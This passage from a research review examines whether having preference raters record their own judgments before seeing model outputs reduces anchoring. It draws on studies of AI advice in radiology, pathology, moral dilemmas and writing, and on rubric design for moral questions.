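A likely objection to committing first is that it anchors raters to their own answers instead of the model's. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that doctors become attached to a diagnosis once they have recorded it, and Barinov and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In line with this, the radiologists in Fogliato's study who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Most of those changes were in cases where they had disagreed with the AI, but they revised only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed.

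None of the three studies tested this explanation, and others are possible. Someone who has finished a case may see little reason to reopen it, and many of the radiologists spent very little time on the AI's output. They may also have had good reason to be confident, because they had already examined the X-ray closely without help. A direct test would give everyone the same time to study a case but have only half of them record an answer before seeing the AI's output.

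Workers in the meal experiment who waited 30 seconds had time to form a view but did not have to record it, which is close to the second half of that comparison. Their results did not differ significantly from those of workers who answered first. Time to think may therefore matter as much as committing to an answer, but each design had only a few dozen users, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

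Research on how people use advice measures how strongly they hold to their first judgments. In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. According to the review in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice (a share called the weight of advice), although 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent. Psychologists call this shortfall advice discounting.

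The 50% rule assumes that the adviser is about as good as the person. Suppose their errors are independent, with variance *a* for the person and *b* for the adviser. If the person puts a weight *w* on the advice, the variance of the final error is $(1-w)^2a + w^2b$, which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With an equally good adviser, *w* is 0.5, and moving only 30% of the way toward the advice makes the typical error about 8% larger than the minimum. If the adviser's typical error is a third of the person's, *w* rises to 0.9, and moving only 30% makes the typical error more than twice the minimum. Holding on to a first answer therefore adds far more error when the advice comes from a much better model than when it comes from a peer. These experiments do not show that recording a first estimate causes people to discount advice, because everyone in the usual design records one.

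### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested how strongly AI advice influences experts who are short of time. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

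The researchers modelled each aided estimate as a mix of the participant's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. On a separate measure, participants moved 48% of the way from their earlier estimate to the AI's prediction without time pressure and 54% with it. More experienced participants moved less.

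These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. A pathologist who ignored the AI would still make a fresh estimate that followed the true percentage, and a good AI's estimate follows it too, so the two would be similar without any influence. Hurried estimates are also less precise, which alone would lower the weight on the earlier estimate and raise the weight on the AI. This is not a test of committing first, because the unaided estimates came two weeks before the aided ones, but it is still a good reason for a team not to rush raters who can see model output.

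The study also shows that AI advice can lower the average error and still do harm. The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so what often matters is whether an estimate reaches that threshold. In 560 estimates, participants followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and in the other direction only 29 times.

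### Help that leaves the verdict to the rater

Recent work suggests that giving people material for a judgment while withholding the AI's verdict may also limit over-reliance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on a task close to ordinary rating work. Online raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

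When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were correct on 84% to 86% of the sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71% for raters without help. On the sentences the model had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

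Raters who saw only the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected from them avoided this trade-off. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79%, compared with 71% without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% without help. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, and neither did a pair of opposing AI arguments, which raters may have ignored.

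The benefit did not last into a later round, when practised raters were correct on 83% of all sentences without help, up from 75% in the first round. The selected evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered it. A team that tests its form on new raters may therefore get a different result a few months later.

An earlier experiment also supports withholding the recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a recommendation and the evidence for it, while others saw evidence for and against all three options but no recommendation. The second group made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice, but were slightly more likely to miss correct advice.

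Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation. This layout is more like a preference comparison. On questions where the model was least confident, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point rise was not significant.

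Xu and colleagues interpret this imbalance as over-reliance. They use the term more loosely than Jain and colleagues do, since participants did no worse when shown the wrong answers than without help. The imbalance does show that a second candidate answer is not enough to make people good at catching a model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also found in their qualitative analysis that participants anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

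The same study also split questions into smaller parts and sent the hard parts to people, and it reports no such imbalance there. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether these participants saw the model's proposed answers, so the result is weak evidence for hiding them. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues had people commit to an answer first, so their studies don't show whether doing so would add anything once the verdict is hidden.

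### What carries over to questions without an answer key

The effects on behaviour should carry over best, because they do not depend on a correct answer. People who see a model's view first tend to end up closer to it, and people who answer first often change little afterwards. Seeing the model's view also makes raters agree more with each other. In the ultrasound study, agreement between the first two radiologists, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.55 unaided, 0.63 when they saw the AI's view after judging for themselves, and 0.72 when they saw it from the start. That is higher than either radiologist's agreement with their own unaided scores four weeks apart (about 0.60). As with suggested labels, more agreement may be good for a medical image but bad for the daughter's question.

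The advantage of seeing the AI's answer immediately does not carry over so easily to questions about a rater's own views. It depends on advice that improves people's answers, and a model's advice offers no such improvement when the question is what a particular rater thinks about lying to a man with dementia. The inequality for *g* and *l* cannot be applied either, because nobody can count how often the model is right. A rater may still judge the factual part of the daughter's question better with relevant research in front of her. But someone has to select the research, and if a model does, it also influences which considerations the rater has in mind.

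On moral questions too, it would be a poor result if raters never changed their first judgment. A rater who first tells the daughter to be honest may find a good reason to reconsider in a candidate that mentions her father's renewed grief. Barinov's distinction between detection and diagnosis suggests that the form of the first judgment could matter. Adding to a list of considerations doesn't require a rater to retract anything, as reversing a recorded verdict does. Experiments on moral advice are more directly relevant to this question than studies of X-ray reading.

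Preference comparisons also differ from all of these tasks because the rater has to judge the model's answers, whereas a radiologist can ignore the AI and keep her diagnosis. A rater who holds on to her first judgment may favour whichever answer is closest to it, even if the other is better argued. Committing first could then reduce anchoring on the model's answers but still produce choices that mostly measure resemblance to the rater's own answer.

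## What committing first does in moral and open-ended tasks

No published study appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to record their own judgments on moral prompts before or after seeing model outputs. In the closest experiments on moral questions, everyone makes a judgment, reads advice and then judges again. These experiments measure how far people move after committing to a judgment, but they have no comparison group that read the same advice first. Some experiments on writing and idea generation vary the order, but their participants produce text instead of rating it.

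### Changing a moral decision after advice

In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) tested whether advice can change moral decisions that people have already made. Wolff recruited 358 people, mostly students at a German university, and reports results for 356. Each person decided what to do in four dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people but kills one other person. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five means pushing a man to his death. In the other two, self-interest conflicts with helping a neighbour or giving to a homeless man.

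After each decision, participants read two sentences of advice that either supported or opposed it. Wolff randomly labelled the advice as coming from ChatGPT or an earlier participant, without changing the wording. Participants then marked on a slider which option they would choose now, and a mark on the other side of the midpoint counted as a switch.

Most people kept their decisions. When the advice opposed their first choice, people switched in 85 of 569 cases (15%), and the rate depended on what that choice was.

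| Dilemma | Switched after first choosing to sacrifice one person or act selfishly | Switched after first choosing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 10 of 31 (32%) | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Switch | 7 of 52 (13%) | 12 of 91 (13%) |
| Neighbour | 17 of 48 (35%) | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| Homeless man | 14 of 57 (25%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

The totals are well below 356 because they count only cases with opposing advice. In three of the four dilemmas, advice was more persuasive when it favoured the more socially approved option. Wolff suggests that such advice gives people an acceptable reason to return to following a norm, while advice to be selfish is easy to dismiss.

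For the everyday dilemmas, Wolff reports an odds ratio of 0.22 among people who first chose the selfish option, meaning that their odds of keeping that choice after opposing advice were about a fifth of their odds after supporting advice. Wolff's model estimates that 93% of them kept their choice after supporting advice and 76% after opposing advice, or odds of about 13 to 1 and 3 to 1. Among people who first chose the altruistic option, the estimates were 97% and 95%. The drop did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it is unclear how much more easily the selfish choosers gave way.

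By the same estimates, about 7% of selfish choices and 3% of altruistic ones flipped even when the advice agreed with them, which gives a rough idea of how many switches opposing advice did not cause. These people may have reconsidered, misread the slider, or been nearly indifferent from the start. For the trolley dilemmas, the raw counts are a better guide than the model. The model estimates that more than 99% of people kept their choice in every condition, but people switched in 34 of the 277 cases with opposing advice (12%).

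Wolff also reports large shifts toward the advice on the slider, even in the trolley dilemmas, where few people switched. In those dilemmas, people who read advice to sacrifice one person ended 34 to 45 points away from people who read advice against it, and the gap in the everyday dilemmas was about 45 points. But the analysis includes only advice that opposed a person's first choice, so everyone who read advice to sacrifice one person had first decided against it, and vice versa. A large gap would therefore appear even if nobody had moved. According to the table's key, people on average ended nearer to their first choice than to the advice. Nobody used the slider before reading the advice, so these ratings cannot show how far anyone moved.

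The share of decisions for sacrifice or self-interest fell only from 33% before the opposing advice to 31% after it, because switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out. This happened only because Wolff gave each of these participants advice against their own view. A model that gives every rater the same advice would push them all in one direction. Suppose 30 of 100 raters hold the less approved view and all 100 read advice against it. At the average switching rate in Wolff's data, about 8 of the 30 would switch, and the developer would record only 22 raters with that view.

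People switched slightly less often when the opposing advice was attributed to ChatGPT (13%) than when it was attributed to a person (17%), but the difference was not significant. As with suggested labels, telling raters that a model wrote the text may do little to reduce its influence on them.

### Movement on a 100-point scale

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants judged dilemmas on the same scale before and after reading advice, so the experiments can measure how far their judgments moved. In the second of the three studies, 490 people in the UK judged an everyday dilemma on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. After this first judgment, participants asked a chatbot some questions of their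 own. They then read advice for one side of the dilemma, which they believed the chatbot had just written, and judged the dilemma again.

Their judgments changed by 18.5 points on average, 22.2 after selfish advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. These averages count movement away from the advice as well as toward it. The paper's regression implies a net movement of about 18 points toward selfish advice and about 9 toward altruistic advice, or about 13 points overall.

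Random variation alone can produce a sizeable average change. Suppose each person has a stable view, and each rating differs from it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. The average absolute difference between two independent ratings by the same person is then

$$E\,|x_2 - x_1| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

With a random error of 10 points, judgments would change by about 11 points on average even without advice. Landes and colleagues had no group that judged twice without advice, so the size of this error is unknown. But random error would not consistently move judgments toward whichever side the advice favoured, so the advice clearly had some effect.

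Before the dilemma, the researchers had the chatbot give useless answers to half of the participants. When one participant asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version as much less trustworthy, but there was no measurable difference in how much the two versions' advice on the dilemma influenced them. A rater who has a low opinion of a model may still be influenced by it.

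In their third study, Landes and colleagues tested whether advice persuades people because of the reasons it gives. All 663 participants judged a dilemma, read advice to take the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. Some of the advice gave sensible reasons, and some gave absurd ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel unappreciated at the lower price. The rest gave only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma.

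A recommendation with sensible reasons was not significantly more persuasive than a bare one. People moved about 7 points toward the bare recommendation, and the pooled figures imply about 10 points with sensible reasons. The study could have missed a benefit as small as that 3-point difference. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether the advice seems good enough and then defer to it. But the bare recommendation also repeated that the laptop would sell for $100 more online, which is the main reason to break the promise. That reminder may have led some people to weigh a reason they already knew.

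The result agrees with the earlier ChatGPT experiment on sacrificing one life to save five, but conflicts with *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, where explanations made AI answers more influential. That study deliberately had a recorded voice, presented as an AI, give answers that violated ordinary moral norms in 12 of 18 dilemmas. This may explain the conflict, since people may want an explanation for a shocking answer more than for advice to accept a better price. Most candidates in a preference comparison are closer to the laptop advice, because developers have trained their models to sound reasonable.

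### Why these studies do not show that answering first helps

To find out whether answering first protects the final judgment, researchers would need to compare two groups who read the same advice. Suppose the advice pushes ratings upward. Let *U* be the average judgment without advice, *F* the average final judgment of people who answer first, and *O* the average judgment of people who see the advice at once. The advice moves people by *F* − *U* if they answer first and by *O* − *U* if they do not. The protection from answering first is the difference between these movements:

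$$(O - U) - (F - U) = O - F$$

Landes and colleagues' second and third studies estimate *U* and *F*, and Wolff's experiment gives similar information about switching, but none of them measures *O*. If people move 7 points after answering first, they might have moved 15 if they hadn't answered first, which would be a strong argument for the protocol. They might also have moved 7 or fewer.

Comparing Landes and colleagues' two studies provides almost no evidence about how answering first affects persuasion. In the first study, 189 participants read the advice before judging anything, and those who read selfish advice ended about 13 points from those who read altruistic advice. In the second, people answered first, and their movements toward selfish and altruistic advice add up to about 26 points. The larger figure could mean that answering first made people easier to persuade, but the studies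 also differed in other ways. The first averaged over six dilemmas, and the researchers kept only two of them for the second, having looked for dilemmas where the advice had worked. They also recruited different people and added the conversation with the chatbot.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also lacks a comparison group that didn't answer first, since everyone judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas, read AI counterarguments, and judged again. Wolff cites earlier work in which advice carried less weight after a decision than before it. That work and the experiments on tasks with known answers make it plausible that answering first also reduces a model's influence on moral judgments, but they do not show by how much.

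Another experiment in Wolff's dissertation is closer to a preference comparison, because people read advice from an AI and a human together before deciding. When both advisers recommended the same option, people were much more likely to choose it. Shared advice raised the odds of sacrificing one person about eightfold and the odds of acting selfishly nearly sixfold. When the advisers disagreed, people followed each about equally often. This fits the idea that two candidate responses are more likely to sway raters when they give the same verdict than when they disagree. However, the conflicting advice could still have swayed individuals, with equal numbers moved in each direction.

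An item's model outputs cannot influence a judgment that the rater records before seeing them. A team that only wants to know what people think before they read a model's answer can therefore use these first judgments, even if committing first turns out not to reduce anchoring in the final ones.

### Writing before or after seeing model text

Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Timing Matters*, 2025) ran the most direct test of order in open-ended work. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own before opening it.

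| Average result | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sense of ownership, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time on the task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The differences in similarity and ownership were significant, but the difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed significance. Qin and colleagues also measured how much each person's ideas varied, and found no significant difference between the groups. Writing first made people's ideas less like the model's without clearly making them more varied.

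Some of this result follows from the design, because people who must write three ideas before they can open GPT-4 cannot copy those three from it. The similarity score may also exaggerate the difference. As the paper describes it, the score combines an idea's similarity to every idea that GPT-4 gave that person. If each of *k* model ideas has similarity *s*, the combined score is $s\sqrt{k}$. A person who asks for nine ideas would then score 50% higher than one who asks for four, even if the typical similarity is the same. People who had GPT-4 from the start may well have asked it for more ideas. A second similarity measure gave the same pattern, but it combined scores in the same way.

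The finding is still useful for a rater-first protocol, which is partly meant to record ideas that the model did not supply. This holds whether writing first made people more original or just prevented early copying. But the experiment does not show that people who wrote first judged GPT-4's ideas better afterwards, and judging is a rater's main task.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined which stage of writing benefits most from a person's contribution. Each story went through planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Some stories were produced only by people or only by AI, while for others people did one type of job and AI did the rest. The study produced 427 stories from 333 participants, and separate judges rated the stories' creativity.

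The all-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than the all-human ones. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as those from the all-AI chains but more varied, and the extra variety remained through the later AI stages. When a person made the revisions, variety also rose, but creativity fell. People who wrote the draft from an AI plan or reviewed an AI draft added much less variety.

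This is some of the best evidence for asking people early, because a human plan written before any AI text did more for variety than a whole human draft. However, there were only 20 to 30 chains of each kind. The AI writers were also building on the human plan, whereas in a preference comparison the model has usually written its candidates before the rater contributes anything. The rater's ideas therefore cannot improve the candidates. They can only affect how the rater judges them, or give the developer something to add later.

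Model text seems to influence people most when it is a complete answer, as the candidates in a preference comparison nearly always are. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote responses closer to it in wording, structure and expressed attitudes. This effect was strongest for finished answers and weaker for outlines. Overall similarity of meaning also rose, but not consistently enough to be significant.

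Editing AI drafts makes them less alike but does not fully remove the similarity. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people changed the AI's first drafts substantially, and those drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were, on measures based on meaning. The final texts were still more alike than texts written without AI. A team that asks raters to correct a model's answer, instead of having them write their own before seeing it, should expect some of the same narrowing in the range of answers.

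Some evidence points the other way. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, and their ideas were more diverse as a group when some of the examples came from AI. But the control group saw other people's ideas and gradually converged on them, so the experiment compared AI examples with human ones, not with having no examples. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who saw a list of AI ideas did slightly worse on originality than the other groups. Both experiments used a brainstorming game and models from 2024 or earlier, so neither is a close guide to how a current model's answer would affect someone thinking about the daughter's dilemma.

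Reminding people of their own values may not be enough. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with AI suggestions. Participants who saw a chart of the AI's supposed values took a smaller share of their text from the AI, by 20% on average, than a comparison group who had filled in a survey of their own values before writing but saw no chart. Every participant completed the survey at some point, and no group wrote without either the survey or the chart beforehand, so the survey may still have helped a little. Even so, stating one's values in general seems a weak substitute for answering the actual prompt.

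### Should a model be able to change a rater's mind?

Even a perfect trial comparing raters who answer before seeing the model's output with raters who answer after would leave a dispute about what counts as success. Suppose those who answered first moved half as far toward the model's view. The protocol may have preserved their independence, or it may have made them stubborn. We couldn't tell which, because the daughter's question has no answer key.

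The case for independence is that developers pay raters for information the model does not already contain. If raters adopt the view in a model's output, their choices train the next model to repeat it. Landes and colleagues add an argument about deference, which means believing something because of who or what recommended it. They draw on philosophers who hold that deferring on moral questions is inauthentic and limits a person's moral understanding. These concerns are mainly about the person's character, but deference also damages the data. A label is supposed to show what the rater thinks of an answer, and a rater who defers only passes on the recommendation. Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation worked about as well as good reasons, which suggests that this may happen often.

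One reason to let raters correct their first judgments is that those judgments can be poor. A rater may decide about the daughter in half a minute, and it would be wrong to discard a better-informed final judgment because a candidate supplied the missing fact. People also learn from friends' advice and from arguments in books, and Landes and colleagues accept that moral advice must have some place in life. In Wolff's everyday dilemmas, people who first chose selfishly kept that choice in 70% of cases after reading advice to be altruistic. Much of this will look like resistance to good advice to anyone who thinks the altruistic option was right, but it is welcome if the goal is to learn what people really think.

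People may even want a model to challenge them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. Participants most often preferred to consult the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, choosing it 40% of the time. A simpler explanation is that the other two advisers recommended the same decision, so people who wanted that decision split their choices between them, while people who wanted the opposite decision had only one adviser to choose. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire, so many participants may have disagreed with it from the start.

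A model might also help people think without recommending an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this with 3,793 adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One version of its chatbot encouraged people to reflect instead of giving them answers. Among people who saw the switch dilemma before the footbridge dilemma, those with this chatbot judged the two more consistently than those without AI. But consistency is not always an improvement, because many people see a real moral difference between diverting a trolley and pushing a man. Only 65% of the people assigned to this chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, so those who finished with the chatbot may have been unusually patient or reflective.

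A team can avoid settling the dispute in advance by recording the first judgment, the final judgment and the reason for any change. Suppose a rater first advises the daughter to tell the truth every time, then prefers the candidate that suggests distraction. If the rater explains that she had not realised he would grieve again each time, she has learned a new fact that the team can check, and this supports using her final judgment. If she writes only that the answer sounded more caring, the team has less reason to think she learned anything.

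Asking for a reason may itself improve the decision. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students each drafted a research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions, half of them deliberately flawed. Some flawed suggestions cited invented references, and others proposed irrelevant data. In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%. Justification did not reduce acceptance of sound suggestions, which was 81% without it and 86% with it.

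This is the selective effect that answering first often failed to produce in tasks with known answers. Writing first did little by itself to protect students from flawed suggestions. All of them had completed their own drafts, yet they still accepted most of the flawed suggestions when they did not have to explain their decisions. But the flaws were fairly objective, and a rater may find it easier to spot an invented reference than a bad moral argument. Tao and colleagues also found that many of the justifications were superficial.

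A team also can't treat the stated reason as the true cause of a change. In Landes and colleagues' third study, people who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they didn't move significantly further than people who read none. Wu's raters likewise gave reasons for choices they had never made. A stated reason is more useful for the claim it contains than as an account of the rater's psychology. The team can check the claim about renewed grief even if the candidate's warm tone changed the rater's mind.

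Keeping both judgments also lets the team use them for different purposes. It can use the first judgments to estimate how many people think it is acceptable for the daughter to lie, since the candidates have not yet narrowed the range of opinion. It can give more weight to final judgments backed by an accurate fact when deciding which candidate gives her better information about her father's condition. The hardest cases are when a rater's moral view changes and she cites no new fact, only a consideration she had overlooked, such as what the daughter can bear. Whether that counts as learning or as the model's influence is partly a moral question, and the team should decide how to treat such changes before it sees which candidate they favour.

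## Choosing what raters write before the reveal

If a rater says after the reveal that she had overlooked what the daughter can bear, a team can check this only if it asked her for considerations at the start. A verdict alone would not show whether she had thought of it. From least to most effort, a team can ask for a verdict with a confidence rating, two or three considerations, a list of criteria for a good answer, or a full answer. The examples below follow one invented rater, who once helped care for an uncle with dementia, through all four.

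### A verdict with a confidence rating

The form shows the daughter's question and a slider from 0 ("never tell him again") to 100 ("tell him every time he asks"). The rater sets the slider to 30 and rates her own confidence 2 out of 5.

This entry can help show whether a candidate's verdict influenced the rater. If she moves the slider to 10 after reading the candidates, she has moved toward B. One change of that size is weak evidence of influence, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual ratings are unstable. A shift in the average across many raters is better evidence.

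The slider can also show that neither candidate gives the advice most raters would give. Candidate A belongs at 100 and candidate B close to 0, so this is true if most raters start between 20 and 60. But the number does not show what they would say. A 30 might mean telling him only on his better days, or only when he asks outright whether she is dead. A rater who rejects the choice between telling and not telling has nowhere to put the slider, so the form needs a "neither" box as well as a "no view" box.

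Raters need a separate question about confidence, because otherwise a 50 could mean "tell him about half the time" or "I have no idea". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) could use a single nine-point scale because its raters were only choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. The scale ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. For each rater, the researchers also found the confidence level above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. No researcher's answer can serve as the standard for the daughter's question, but a team could instead find the confidence level above which a rater gives the same verdict to a repeated prompt 80% of the time.

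A low confidence rating often means that the verdict is a guess. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons, though less useful than confident ones, still improved their reward model. This may not hold for moral verdicts, so it is safer to keep the guesses but give them less weight.

A team cannot train an ordinary reward model directly on first verdicts, because they do not compare two answers. The team can still use them to estimate how opinion is divided.

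Earlier items also influence how people use sliders. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experiments with 1,640 raters, who scored how positive customer reviews were from 1 to 5. People who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores afterwards, and people who began with very negative ones gave higher scores. The paper proposes that raters score a few calibration items before the main batch, which the team then discards. Starting with three well-chosen reviews reduced the average error over the next 15 from 0.58 to 0.47 points, while starting with three random reviews reduced it only to 0.54.

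The selection rules were to start with a review that isn't extreme, put a very negative one second and a middling one third, and end with two reviews on which people mostly agree. The researchers derived these rules from food reviews, using a statistical model that was right only 61% of the time, but the rules also worked on hotel reviews.

Calibration items address anchoring on earlier items, and the experiments involved no model output. The experiments also measured error as distance from the average rater, which is reasonable for a review but not for the daughter's question, where a rater far from the average may simply disagree. A team could still use calibration items to teach raters the scale, starting each session with a few moral prompts that cover the whole slider, without telling raters which scores are right.

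### Two or three considerations

Asked for the points that matter most, the same rater writes:

> He grieves all over again each time he hears it.
>
> He may be asking because he is lonely, not because he wants to know.
>
> She has to be able to live with what she tells him.

The team learns more about the candidates from these lines than from the slider. Candidate A comes close to the first point when it tells the daughter to stay with him, but it does not treat his grief as a reason to stop. Although the candidates reach opposite verdicts, neither mentions his loneliness or what the daughter can live with. The team knows that the rater had both considerations in mind before she read either candidate.

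If she later gives his right to know as the reason for her choice, the team can also see that it was not on her list. She may have got it from candidate A, or she may have thought it too obvious to write down.

Writing considerations down may also help raters keep using them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference comparisons so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, and they tended to skip the later parts of both answers. The blurring may itself have discouraged rereading. But if raters seldom return to the prompt while they choose, they have to remember anything they noticed in it while they read two answers.

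Before comparing two summaries, raters in a study by Stiennon and colleagues wrote down what they took each one to mean, without having seen the original post. The researchers found that these "naive interpretations" brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might have missed. The raters had already read the summaries, most of which came from models, so this was not a rater-first design. The step is still a useful precedent for getting people to record an impression before new information changes it, though the paper doesn't measure how much it helped.

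The most common mistake raters make is writing a platitude. "Be kind to him" would fit almost any prompt about a sick parent, and both candidate outputs are kind in their way, so the phrase doesn't help distinguish them or show what they lack. It is better to ask raters for something that a careless answer to this particular question would miss. Even then, their lists may be thin, as they were for the people working without AI in Choi's study, so an omission is weak evidence that a rater thinks a consideration unimportant.

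Someone also has to decide which candidates cover which considerations before the team can count anything. If a model does this, a person should check a sample, because the model may label "she has to be able to live with it" as a general point about honesty.

### A list of criteria for a good answer

A consideration says what matters, whereas a criterion says what an answer must do about it, in a form that a judge can mark yes or no. Each criterion usually has a weight, which is negative for faults. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate an answer's score as

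$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The rater's list for the daughter's question might look like this, with the marks that each candidate would get.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests finding out why he is asking | 3 | No | No |
| Warns that he may grieve afresh each time he hears the news | 2 | No | No |
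| Takes account of what the daughter can bear | 2 | No | No |
| Gives her something to say or do when he asks | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the best reply may change as his condition does | 1 | No | No |
| Makes her feel guilty for asking | −2 | No | No |

Both candidates score 2 out of 10, or 0.2. A preference comparison would have recorded that one beat the other, but this list shows that they are equally poor and where they fall short. The team can also train a model directly on the score, using another model to mark the criteria, without needing pairs of answers.

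Several published projects have asked experts for lists of this kind, but not all of them hid model output from the experts. The clearest precedent is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,147 difficult preference comparisons. Two people independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the candidate answers, so that they wouldn't fit the criteria to an answer they already liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, and the team checked some of the merged lists against other model answers.

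For moral questions, *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. They wrote an average of 23 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with weights from −3 to +3. The instructions gave them the dilemma but no model's answer, so they wrote the criteria before seeing any candidates. However, a model had expanded many of the dilemmas, with instructions to raise the tension and end with a two-way choice. The framing of this model-written text may have narrowed the experts' thinking, much as two opposed candidates would. A second expert then edited the first expert's list instead of writing a new one, so their judgments were less independent than those in *RubricBench* at that stage.

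HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, is a less certain precedent. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation after filters had removed unsuitable conversations. This order doesn't show whether the physicians had already read any candidate answers, and a language model had generated most of the conversations anyway. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals had a multi-turn conversation with a model before writing their criteria in about 30% of cases. In those cases, the experts had already read a model's views on the problem, so their criteria don't count as first judgments here.

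A list of criteria can be flawed because it requires one line of argument. *MoReBench* instructed its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever they concluded. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the experts' lists broke this rule, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In one dilemma, the strongest climber on a mountaineering team, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. Answers earn credit for conceding that pressing on may better respect the wishes of Alex's friend Maya, but a good case for turning back could easily omit that point. In the daughter's case, the criterion "Explains why honesty matters more than comfort" would have the same fault.

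Such lists don't always favour one verdict. Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. Even these arguments fell well short of full marks. A sensible answer to the daughter cannot discuss twenty things, and a model trained on a long list may learn to recite them all. To counter this, *MoReBench* also reports a score that shrinks as answers get longer.

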